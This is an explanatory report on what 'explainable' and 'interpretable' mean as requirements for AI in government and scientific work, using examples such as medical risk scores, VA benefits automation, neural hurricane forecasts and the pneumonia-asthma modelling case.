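# Explainability and interpretability as requirements for AI in scientific and government work

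## Why modern AI systems are hard to explain

Guidelines for artificial intelligence in research and public administration often require systems to be both explainable and interpretable. "Explainable" usually means that people can get an account of why a system produced an output. "Interpretable" usually means that someone can study how the system works inside, although official documents sometimes swap the two meanings. Both requirements are easy to meet for a simple scoring rule. They became hard to meet when engineers stopped writing rules by hand and let a computer procedure derive them from examples. They are hardest to meet for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Agencies now use or plan to use these models to classify files and draft text.

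### A score, a network and a language model

Doctors use the CHADS₂ score to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2015) reproduces the instructions, which fit in one sentence: a patient gets one point each for recent heart failure, high blood pressure, an age of 75 or more, and diabetes, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A woman of 78 with high blood pressure and an earlier stroke scores 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. If somebody misread her blood pressure and it is actually normal, she can work out for herself that her score is 3. A panel of experts chose the points, according to *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), so in principle one could ask them why an earlier stroke is worth two points rather than three.

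Such scores go back at least to criminal-justice work in the 1920s, and a computer can also build one from records of past cases. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) sets out the task as a choice of whole numbers $\lambda_j$ between −10 and 10, one for each fact $x_j$ about a case, that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Loss}(f, z_i) \;+\; C \cdot (\text{number of nonzero } \lambda_j), \qquad f(x)=\sum_j \lambda_j x_j$$

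Here $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the past cases, the loss measures how badly the score $f$ does on each of them, and $C$ is the penalty for each extra line in the points table. A rule learned from data can therefore still be readable. This one is readable because its designers allowed only a short sum of named facts with small coefficients.

A neural network is also a great deal of multiplying and adding, without those restrictions. Its basic part, a unit, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero if it is not:

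$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k + b)$$

(Engineers use other functions in place of the maximum, but the principle is the same.) The units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's results as its input. The weights $w$ and constants $b$ are the network's parameters, which in ordinary use stay fixed across inputs. The values $a$ are its activations, which change with the input. Even a toy network has far more parameters than the five in CHADS₂. One that sorts 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, with a single middle layer of 100 units and ten outputs, has (784 × 100 + 100) + (100 × 10 + 10) = 79,510 parameters.

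Training sets the network's parameters, which start out random. The computer runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error with a loss $L$, and calculates whether a small increase in each parameter $\theta$ would raise or lower that loss. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\partial L/\partial\theta$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and repeats. After many thousands of rounds, the network classifies digits well, including digits from outside the training set.

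The programmers specified the layout of the layers and the training procedure, neither of which mentions the crossbar of a 7 or the loop of a 6. Jenna Burrell, who studies the social side of computing, used this kind of network as an example in her 2016 paper *How the machine "thinks"*. She pointed out that it does not divide the job into steps a person would recognise, such as finding a horizontal bar and then a closed oval. Anyone who has the file can print all the parameters, and each step is school arithmetic, but the parameters have no labels explaining what they represent. A person assigned one of the points in CHADS₂ to diabetes, whereas the forty-first unit of the middle layer computes some mixture of pixels that happened to lower the loss. That mixture may well correspond to something a person could describe, but finding out takes research.

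A large language model is a neural network whose inputs and outputs are tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. The model uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one, usually partly at random, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, and then train it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers.

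A model that uses 70 billion parameters for every token needs about 140 billion multiplications and additions per token, so a 400-token letter takes about 56 trillion. A clerk checking one operation per second would need about 1.8 million years. Unlike CHADS₂, the model also involves chance, so the same file can produce a differently worded letter on another run. Anyone can ask the model for its reasons and receive fluent ones, but it generates them token by token, as it did the answer, and they may not match what caused that answer.

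### Secrecy, skill and scale

People call software a black box for three largely unrelated reasons, which Burrell's paper distinguishes. Some opacity is deliberate, as when a company protects a trade secret or an agency keeps its fraud checks secret so that fraudsters cannot work around them. Some comes from a lack of technical skill, because most people cannot read code even when it is published. The third kind comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which it operates, because a procedure that tunes a huge number of parameters together need not produce a rule that resembles human reasoning.

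Different causes of opacity need different remedies. Disclosure addresses secrecy, even if only to an auditor bound to confidentiality. Education addresses a lack of skill, or the affected person can hire an expert. Suppose a claimant's lawyer obtains every file behind a decision and hires a good engineer to read them. If the system was a points table, they will know within hours why the claim failed. If it was a large language model, they will have billions of numbers from which they could not readily tell why. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, already put the public in roughly this position. With closed models, which are available only through their owner's service, secrecy is an additional obstacle.

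In July 2026, the chief scientist of the US Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, told a House subcommittee that generative AI systems are largely "black boxes", meaning that even their designers may not fully understand how they generate outputs. He said this could make it harder for users and the agency itself to detect error or misuse (Thomas, 2026, *VA Disability Benefits*).

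Scale does not account for every bad explanation. Readable rules make a good explanation possible, but someone still has to write it and check it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has a system that grants death benefits to veterans' survivors with no human involvement, by applying predefined rules that people wrote and can read. Yet *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), by the department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), found that summaries of the evidence were incomplete and that "favorable findings", the points settled in the claimant's favour, were missing. The law requires both. At least 8,000 decisions or letters had these deficiencies, in a period with an estimated 8,100 grants. VA OIG also found that the department's modernisation plan had not fully explained to Congress that some claims were handled entirely by automation.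 That is closest to Burrell's first sort of opacity, whether or not anyone intended it, and the same omission could have happened just as easily with a points table.

### Two cases

A disability benefits agency with more claims than its staff can handle might use a language model to help process them. The agency gives the model each claimant's medical records, work history, and personal statement. The model assigns the claim to a queue (likely to succeed, likely to fail, or more evidence needed) and drafts a letter with reasons. A caseworker reads the draft, may change it, and signs it. Nothing in this process guarantees that the reasons in the letter are the ones that determined the queue.

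The agency is imaginary, but real agencies have similar plans. The VA's disability programme paid over $195 billion to more than 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal year 2025. Thomas told the subcommittee that the department expects generative AI to take on document intake, classification and "preliminary adjudication" of claims. U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs* reports that a VA official, Robert Orifici, assured Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim. (The fully automatic grants that the inspector general examined were for survivors' claims, a different benefit.) For a Social Security Administration project, Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* lists among the aims "flagging potential issues in decision rationales", the reasons that human adjudicators give for their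 decisions.

In the other case, a storm is a few days from the coast, and a forecaster must decide where to issue a warning. Her conventional models, which calculate the weather from equations written by physicists, predict landfall well to the west. A neural weather model, whose parameters were set by training on records of past weather, predicts landfall further east. A warning in the wrong place would cause some towns to evacuate unnecessarily and leave others unprepared.

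*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October 2026 conventional models at first sent Hurricane Isaias towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The storm came ashore in the Panhandle, near Destin. A month earlier, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) had shown that the model's track forecasts for the season so far were more accurate than the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center. That record is a good reason to take the model's forecasts seriously, but it does not explain why the model predicts a particular track for a given storm.

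Mistakes are also easier to detect in the storm forecast than in the claim decision. Within a week, forecasters can compare the storm's actual path with each model's prediction. A wrongly refused claim looks the same in the files as a rightly refused one until someone appeals, and a claimant who cannot tell why she was refused is poorly placed to appeal.

### Who wants an account, and what for

People affected by a decision want to do something about it. A benefits claimant might accept it, send in a missing document, or appeal. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) lists recourse and contestation as the purposes of people in her position. She needs to know which facts counted against her and which of them she could correct, and a network's activations are no use to her for that. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what people without AI training need to know about automated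 decisions, concludes that current explanations rarely meet the needs of those affected. It also draws attention to information about intention, which no description of the computation would provide.

Operators, such as a caseworker with a draft letter or a forecaster with two storm tracks, want help deciding whether to act on an output and grounds to justify themselves afterwards. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) describes these needs well but puts operators and the people they decide about into one community of "users". That grouping is awkward for a benefits office, because the caseworker can overrule the model before the letter goes out, while the claimant can only react once it has arrived. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), which works from legal requirements, keeps the two apart. It also separates operators who must approve every output from those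 who monitor the system and can stop it. Operators who monitor the system will care more about signs of general malfunction than about any single case.

Overseers are the auditors, regulators, courts and legislators who answer for the system as a whole. They want to know whether it complies with the law across thousands of cases, so an explanation of one letter is of limited use to them. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that this group may ask for rigorous documentation, and that this formality can conflict with the simplicity end users want. One document is therefore unlikely to serve both the claimant and the inspector general.

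Scientists want to learn something about the world. An atmospheric researcher reviewing a hurricane season will ask whether a neural model's parameters capture a regularity in how storms move that conventional models miss, or a quirk of the training records that will not hold in some later year. An explanation that satisfies a forecaster on the night of a storm may be useless for answering that question.

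Developers also need explanations of their systems, to find faults. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* observes that many explanation methods were built primarily for developers and AI researchers. It is therefore unclear how well these methods suit anyone else.

### The demand becomes a government programme

In the United States, explaining AI systems became a funded government aim with the Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme of DARPA, the research agency of the Department of Defense. DARPA formulated the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the resulting software toolkit. Eleven teams developed new learning techniques and ways of presenting explanations, a twelfth worked on the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

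Early AI programs reasoned by explicit logic and could print a trace of every step, but Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, recalled that these traces did not give users enough to understand the systems. They wrote that DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable" to reflect its interest in human understanding and the psychology of explanation. The agency asked for systems that could explain their rationale, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they would behave in future. It planned to judge success through experiments with people, measuring among other things whether users performed their tasks better and trusted the system appropriately.

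Gunning and Aha also reported an apparent tension between performance and explainability, in that the most accurate methods are often the least explainable. The programme aimed to offer more options for balancing the two. It was meant to help people who rely on a system's output at work, and Gunning and Aha give the examples of an intelligence analyst deciding which flagged activity to investigate and an operator sending an autonomous vehicle along a route. Both users are in much the same position as the caseworker and the forecaster, and have little in common with a claimant who has been refused.

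## What explainability and interpretability mean

DARPA chose the word "explainable" because of its interest in human understanding. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, associates that interest with "interpretability" instead. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in light of the system's purpose. According to the chapter, transparency can show what happened in the system, explainability can show how the system made a decision, and interpretability can show why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. NIST is revising the framework, so these definitions may change.

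### Mechanism and meaning

Broniatowski (2021) drew the same distinction in an earlier NIST report, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, deriving it from experimental psychology. According to the theory he relies on, people store a message in several forms at once, from exact detail to a rough gist, and prefer to base decisions on the roughest form that still lets them make the distinction they need. For Broniatowski, an interpretation is a gist that relates an output to a person's goals and background knowledge. An explanation is a detailed description of the process that produced the output, and mostly suits technical staff looking for faults. Both depend on the audience, so he tells designers to ask "explainable or interpretable for whom?"

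His shortest example is a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. A driver can act on the interpretation without knowing anything about fuel flow, but a mechanic couldn't use it to decide where to start.

A longer example concerns a program that recommends rejecting someone's application to rent a home. The interpretation is that the applicant is a risk because she has no rental history. She needs no knowledge of machine learning to understand this, and it tells her what to do, which is to build up a history. The explanation describes the calculation. Broniatowski supposes that the program uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and invented numbers show how that would go. Let $h$ be the applicant's years of rental history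 and $m$ her income as a multiple of the rent:

$$s = -1 + 0.5h + 0.3m, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

An applicant with no rental history and an income of three times the rent gets $s = -0.1$ and $p \approx 0.48$. If the program requires at least 0.65, it rejects her. With two years of history, she would have reached 0.71. The complete calculation does not show that rental history is the problem, because her history adds exactly zero to the sum. Someone has to compare her with applicants who have a history to see that she lost the home because she had none. Broniatowski likewise expects that an analyst with the equation and the right expertise might notice this.

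The rental example also shows a weakness in the distinction between explanation and interpretation. Broniatowski uses the applicant's lack of rental history as the interpretation, then imagines a human assessor who gives the same fact as a "causal explanation" of why the application failed.

Broniatowski's medical example shows the difference between explanation and interpretation more clearly. A model adds up a patient's symptoms, puts the chance of a bacterial infection at 5 to 10 percent, and recommends against antibiotics. The explanation lists the symptoms, the coefficients and the sum. The interpretation for the doctor is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, could have uncomfortable side effects, and could harm other people if used needlessly. Side effects and harm to others are good reasons not to prescribe, but they are not among the model's variables. An interpretation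 in his sense can therefore be sound and useful without describing what caused the output.

### The same words the other way round

Stall, Cervone and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical and Responsible Use of AI/ML*, drew up principles for Earth and space scientists through the American Geophysical Union (AGU), a professional society. They define interpretability as how the data influence the results, which should come from the model itself and "not from post hoc exploration". They define explainability as a simplified understanding of the data, model and results that someone can put into words, and they say researchers must ensure that both expert and non-expert users can understand the results. These definitions roughly reverse those of NIST, which uses explainability to refer to the mechanism and interpretability to refer to the user's understanding.

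The reversal is not complete, because the AGU checklist for explainability also includes a question about whether researchers have explored what the model has learned in its "latent space", meaning its internal representations. Stall and colleagues also describe research with US National Weather Service forecasters, who understood the terms in a third way. They associated explainability with how understandable a model was to them and the people they served, and interpretability with good visualisations.

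The conflict between these definitions could matter in a contract. Suppose the disability agency requires an "explainable" model, and the supplier delivers a technical file with every variable, coefficient and step of the calculation. The supplier has a good case under NIST's definition, because the file represents the model's mechanism. It fails the AGU's definition, because caseworkers and claimants cannot follow it. If the contract says "interpretable" instead, the same file does well under the AGU's definition but badly under NIST's, because it does not tell anyone what a score means for a claim. NIST does advise tailoring descriptions of a system to the reader's role, knowledge and skill, which would help a caseworker who knew to insist on it. Neither document is a certification scheme, but an agency that copies a term from either one without its definition lets the supplier choose which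 meaning applies.

### How other fields use the terms

Much of computer science distinguishes the two terms by whether a model is designed to be understood or is explained afterwards. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. A rule that risk may only rise with age would be such a constraint. She criticises the use of "explanation" for a second model that imitates most of a black box's behaviour, which she thinks is misleading because the imitation may rely on different factors from the original. She also argues that interpretability varies too much by domain to have an all-purpose definition.

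Climate scientists have adopted a similar division. In *Ethics in climate AI*, Acquaviva, Barnes and colleagues (2024) recommend models that are either intrinsically interpretable, because they are made of parts with interpretable behaviour, or explainable after the fact, for example through a simpler surrogate model. They also propose broadening explainability to include testing how a system responds to many different inputs.

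In physics, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) ties interpretability to a model's structure and explainability to its scientific content. Newton's law of gravity would be equally interpretable with a wrong value for the gravitational constant, because its form would be just as easy to follow. Explaining a model means connecting what it has learned to existing knowledge of the physical system. This kind of explanation is meant for scientists, so a letter telling a claimant why a decision was made would not count.

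In research on language models, "interpretability" has come to mean the study of a model's internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, and defines *mechanistic* interpretability as the branch that studies internal mechanisms. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) contrasts mechanistic interpretability with "local explainability", which concerns the output a model generates for a particular task. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes explainability methods as giving insight into a model's behaviour from the outside, without necessarily revealing the mechanism.

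In Technical Specification 6254, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) use "explainability" as an umbrella term for whatever enables a given audience to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. They acknowledge that some circles call this "interpretability" and use "explainability" differently. They define an explanation as the result of expressing reasons so that humans can understand them, and an interpretation as the result of a human understanding those reasons.

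| Source | Explainability or explanation | Interpretability or interpretation | Term nearest to the inner workings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Representation of a system's mechanisms ("how") | Meaning of an output, given the system's purpose ("why") | Explainability |
| Broniatowski | Detailed description of the process behind an output | Gist that gives an output meaning for a decision | Explainability |
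| Stall and colleagues (AGU) | Simplified understanding that words can convey to experts and non-experts | How data influence results, drawn from the model itself | Interpretability |
| Rudin | Second model that imitates a black box | Model form that is useful to someone or respects domain knowledge | Interpretability |
| Acquaviva and colleagues | Account of behaviour after the fact, for example through a surrogate | Model made of pieces with interpretable behaviour | Interpretability |
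| Gambhir and colleagues | Link between an interpreted model and scientific knowledge | Ability to understand or approximate the inner workings | Interpretability |
| Atakishiyev and colleagues | Secondary methods that show why a model produced an output | Understanding of the inner workings without extra processing | Interpretability |
| ISO/IEC | Property that lets an audience comprehend the reasons for behaviour | Human understanding of those reasons | No separate term |

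From here on, this report uses "explanation" to mean an account of a system's output for the people who use the system, oversee it or are affected by its decisions. "Interpretation" means a study of the internal workings that produce the output. These definitions fit DARPA's choice of word and current usage in language-model research, and they are closer to the AGU's usage than to NIST's. NIST's usage is roughly the reverse of this report's. By these definitions, both of Broniatowski's statements about the engine light are explanations, because each is a short account that a driver could be given. An interpretation would be a study of the car's program.

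### Transparency

Transparency, a third notion, concerns access to information. ISO/IEC defines a transparent system as one whose relevant stakeholders receive appropriate information about it, such as its data sources, limitations and design choices. It does not treat transparency as part of explainability. NIST also treats transparency as distinct, and adds that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair. Stall and colleagues separate the terms less strictly, calling explainability and interpretability "integral aspects of transparency".

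A public body can have any of the three without the others. An agency that published its language model's parameters would be highly transparent, but its claimants would be no better off than the lawyer who obtained every file. ISO/IEC's definition of intrinsic interpretability requires that people can understand the information as well as obtain it. The staff who hold a secret points table can follow every step, although the public has no access to it.

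### Four hard cases

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, and textbooks usually count it among the readable models. A tree with 5,000 branches, each ending in a decision, contains 4,999 questions, but if it is well balanced, any single case passes through at most 13 of them. A refused claimant can therefore receive an exact list of the answers that led to her refusal. This explanation is perfectly faithful, meaning that it matches what caused the output. But nobody can hold all 4,999 questions in mind, so an auditor who wants to know how the tree treats claimants without a fixed address would need a computer to search the branches.

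Lipton (2016) anticipated this case in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He calls a model "simulatable" if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, and notes that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the length of the path to one decision. He concludes that trees, rules and linear models are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep tree. He seems right about reading the whole model, but a deep tree is still less opaque than a large network because every question in the tree has a plain meaning.

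A linear model with meaningless inputs has the opposite problem. Suppose the agency's supplier compresses each medical file into three unnamed numbers and scores the claim as $0.8z_1 - 1.3z_2 + 0.4z_3$. A file with the values 1, 0.5 and 2 scores 0.8 − 0.65 + 0.8 = 0.95. If the threshold is 1, the claim fails, and the claimant learns that her second number was too high. Anyone can follow this calculation, but nobody can use it to work out what in her medical file lowered the score. Lipton would say the model lacks "decomposability", his term for a model in which each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.

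How much interpretability can be recovered depends on how the three numbers were produced. If each is a weighted sum of named facts, an engineer can substitute those sums into the formula and recover a weight for every fact. If a neural network produced them, the formula is only the last step of an opaque model, so calling the system linear is misleading. Even when the inputs are named, their weights need careful interpretation. Lipton points out that the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

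A language model can write the kind of readable rationale that the linear model lacks. The draft letter might tell a claimant that her records show no treatment in the past two years, which she can understand, check and correct by sending in the missing records. But if that reason did not determine the queue, the letter is plausible, meaning that it can convince a person, without being faithful. Lipton gives an early example in which researchers trained one model to choose actions in a game and another to explain them. The second model learned to reproduce explanations that human players had given, so its output could sound right whether or not it described the first model's choices.

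ISO/IEC's definition of explanation covers both rationales, which identify causes that affected the decision, and justifications, which give enough information to choose the decision without assuming anything about what actually affected it. The draft letter could therefore qualify as a justification even if the model never used the fact it cites. It is also an explanation under the convention adopted here, though possibly an unfaithful one. The distinction between rationale and justification is more useful than the word "explanation" to a public body that must give its real reasons.

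The last case is a circuit description, a map of the parts of a network that carry out a computation and the connections between them. If researchers produced a complete and correct one for the agency's model, with 40,000 parts, they would have a full interpretation that the caseworker couldn't read. Real descriptions fall well short of that standard. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026), a case study of Anthropic's circuit research, notes that the method leaves out some of the model's processing and has large error terms. It also argues that the categories and labels that make such a map readable come from the humans who study it. If so, someone would have to decide what to call the parts of even a complete map before a claimant could learn anything from it.

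Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, would object that the map is already an explanation. On one classic account in the philosophy of science, explaining an event means deducing it from laws and particular facts. Replacing one law with a hundred that jointly imply it makes the deduction longer, but it is still a deduction. They argue that a complex explanation is harder to understand but is still an explanation, and that "interpretation" means turning one explanation into another that people understand better. This is a coherent use of the words, and the 40,000-part map easily counts as an explanation under it. But it is a poor guide for a benefits office, which has a duty to give explanations its readers can understand.

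### Whether either property entails the other

Interpretation and explanation can each exist without the other. Someone can follow every step of the linear model, or have the whole circuit map, and still be unable to give a claimant an explanation. A language model can write a fluent letter of explanation while its workings remain unknown.

Gambhir and colleagues disagree on the second point. They hold that explainable models are generally also interpretable, since a scientist must identify what some part or behaviour of a model is before connecting it to physics. This follows largely from their definition, which begins with a model "that we have interpreted". They also use a broad notion of interpretation. For example, they see a partial gain in interpretability when scientists can test how a fast substitute for a physics simulation responds to different noise levels, even though its workings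 are opaque. Acquaviva and colleagues recommend much the same testing but call it explainability.

A weaker version of their claim holds even after the change of vocabulary. Nobody can know that an explanation is faithful without some evidence about what caused the output. That evidence can come from inside the model or from experiments on the inputs. If the agency adds two years of treatment records to a claimant's file and the model still puts the claim in the same queue, the letter's stated reason looks doubtful, and no one has had to examine the model's parameters. Showing that an explanation is faithful therefore requires causal evidence, which a convincing paragraph doesn't provide, but it doesn't require a full interpretation of the model.

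### Is the distinction only verbal?

Explainability and interpretability differ in substance, even though NIST and the AGU can swap the two words. The labels are arbitrary, and Broniatowski warns that terms for abstract system qualities like these tend to have several meanings or to share a meaning with other terms. But whichever labels an agency uses, a claimant still cannot read the circuit map, and the fluent letter is still not evidence about the network. The dispute is not merely verbal, because the agency would need two different pieces of evidence even after both sides had defined their terms.

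Lipton's objection applies even to "interpretability" on its own. He found that papers regularly called models interpretable without defining the word, and that their motives and technical notions differed so much that the word had to refer to several things. Besides simulatability and decomposability, he lists algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably reaches a single best solution, but there was no such guarantee for deep networks. He adds post hoc explanations, produced after the model has given its output, which may be useful without showing how the model works. Since a model can have some of these properties and lack others, he denies that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks in every sense.

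Krishnan (2020) goes further in *Against Interpretability*, arguing that "interpretability" and related words lack precise meanings when applied to algorithms, which makes them hard to use on the problems that led people to demand interpretability. According to Erasmus and colleagues, she also argues that the search for definitions limits the remedies to making networks more transparent, when other remedies exist. They find this point compelling but reply that it is no reason to give up on defining interpretability, particularly when so many authors confuse it with related terms.

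Räz (2024) gives the best reply to both critics in *ML interpretability*. He accepts that interpretability is heterogeneous but denies that this makes it obscure. He examines simple models one at a time and sets out what people can understand about each. In a linear model, each weight shows how strongly an input counts, the contributions add up, and the same change in an input always has the same effect. A decision tree is intelligible for a different reason, because it divides the possible cases into regions and gives each region a simple answer. Räz agrees with Lipton that large linear models become hard to understand, but observes that this happens to every kind of model as the number of inputs grows, which makes interpretability a matter of degree.

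Räz's reply works because it stops treating interpretability as a single property, which was the idea Lipton attacked. Lipton asked for much the same thing when he wrote that any claim about interpretability should fix a specific definition. His criticism therefore still applies in full to a rule that requires a system to be "interpretable" without defining the term. The supplier of the 5,000-branch tree could claim to comply because anyone can trace a single decision, and an auditor could reject the tree because no one can survey the whole. They would agree on every fact about the model, but the rule would not determine who was right.

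## Why guidelines ask for both

Official guidelines rarely argue for requiring both explanation and interpretation. They mostly list the two beside other good properties, such as fairness and security. A reader has to piece the reasoning together from several documents, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. People who act on a system's output, or are subject to it, need an account they can use.
2. A system can give the right output on the wrong grounds.
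3. An account written for users may not reveal those grounds.
4. So someone must also be able to examine the system's workings.

Each of the premises is true in some form, but the conclusion is narrower than they justify.

### An account people can use

The *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020), a guide for staff of US intelligence agencies, recommends methods that let "users, overseers, and the public, as appropriate" understand how and why a system generated its outputs. It also recommends that staff consider how they would respond if a reader of their intelligence asked, "How do you know this?" If an analyst can only answer that the computer produced it, the reader has no way to weigh the claim.

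However, a good reply does not have to describe the system's reasoning. The framework's follow-up questions are about the data and tools, the measured accuracy, and how anyone independently verified the results. A forecaster might be satisfied with those answers, but someone whose claim was refused still would not know which fact to correct.

People also act on outputs without any account of the model. Stall and colleagues imagine a resident who gets a phone message telling her to evacuate before a hurricane, based on an AI model's output. They expect that most people would not trust that alone. They then ask about the same advice from the National Weather Service, a local television meteorologist or a neighbour, any of whom could be relying on an AI model. A resident who evacuates on the Weather Service's advice is trusting the forecaster, so the forecaster, not the resident, needs an account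 of the model. The first premise is therefore strongest for people who must justify or contest a decision, and weaker for everyone else the decision affects.

### The pneumonia case

The intelligence framework states the second premise: "AI can achieve the anticipated outcome despite using inappropriate criteria." *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-documented example from medicine. In the mid-1990s, several institutions took part in a project that used machine learning to predict whether a pneumonia patient would die. They aimed to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients.

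Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of records, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, the weighted-sum method from the rental example. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.

The team was also testing a method that was less accurate than the networks but learned readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team showed this rule to the project's doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually admitted these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

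A model that had learned this pattern would predict deaths accurately for as long as asthmatics kept receiving that care. But the predictions were meant for deciding who should be admitted, and the model would have classed asthmatics as safe to treat at home, where their risk was much higher. Testing it on more records would not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatics in those records had received intensive care too.

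The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. It knew several ways to repair them, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients, but rejected them because nobody could tell what else needed repair. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct this by changing one weight from negative to positive.

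Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They used a model that is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable:

$$s = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The risk score $s$ converts to a probability as in the rental example. Each $f_j$ is a curve, learned from the data, that shows how one fact, such as age, raises or lowers the score. Each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of facts and can be drawn as a heat map. The pneumonia model had 46 single-fact terms and ten pair terms, so a doctor could look through all of them.

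The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. An expert could repair the model by deleting the term or redrawing it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a patient's other terms add up to −2.0 and asthma contributes −0.3, so her predicted risk of death is about 9 percent. If an expert changes the asthma term to +0.3, her predicted risk rises to about 15 percent, and the rest of the model stays the same.

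The model also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each lowered the predicted risk, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s team was apparently right to worry about patterns it had not found. The readable model was also nearly as accurate as the neural networks, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these records. It scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression.

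The case supports the premise that a system can pass every available test on grounds that will fail in use, which is slightly different from giving a right output on wrong grounds. In the slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) noted that the unrepaired model is correct for a health insurer, who wants to know how patients fare with the care they actually get. The model needs repair only before anyone uses it to decide on treatment, where its outputs, as well as its grounds, would have been wrong.

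The premise can also be literally true as the intelligence agencies word it. Their framework warns against bias that affects civil liberties, including freedom from undue government intrusion on religion. A model that flagged people partly by their religion might be right about many of them, but religion would still be an inappropriate criterion.

### What an explanation leaves out

Caruana and colleagues trained the same kind of model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 facts about each patient. For one example patient, with a 93 percent predicted chance of returning, they listed the six terms that added most to the risk score. Four counted the patient's hospital stays over different periods, and two were medicines. Together they added about 1.5 points. Going from the average rate of 9 percent to 93 percent takes almost 5 points, so the list, though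 accurate, leaves more than two-thirds of the difference unexplained.

Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms give only part of the explanation. Anyone who has their model can add up the remaining terms. If the model were opaque, a reader of such a list could not easily tell how much was missing.

Explanations also leave out some grounds because nobody knows about them yet. Stall and colleagues want researchers to write a high-level explanation for non-technical readers, covering the data, the model, the results, and known assumptions and biases. Before the rule-learning method produced its asthma rule, an honest explanation of this kind for the pneumonia networks would have omitted the asthma problem.

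Yet the rule was short and plain enough for any doctor to understand. If it had appeared on a patient's chart as a reason for sending her home, her doctor would probably have objected. An explanation can therefore show that a decision rests on bad grounds, if it comes from the actual computation and includes the relevant part.

### Whether someone must look inside

Researchers on the 1990s project discovered the asthma problem through a second, readable model trained on patient records, not by examining the neural networks' workings. Doctors recognised why the pattern was there. The case is therefore better evidence for Rudin's advice to use interpretable models in high-stakes decisions than for studying opaque ones.

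Experiments might also have worked. An analyst could have run every patient's record through the networks with and without asthma and compared the predictions. Checking all 46 facts this way would take 46 experiments, and checking every pair would take 1,035, which a computer could easily do. A doctor would still have to review the results, as with the readable model.

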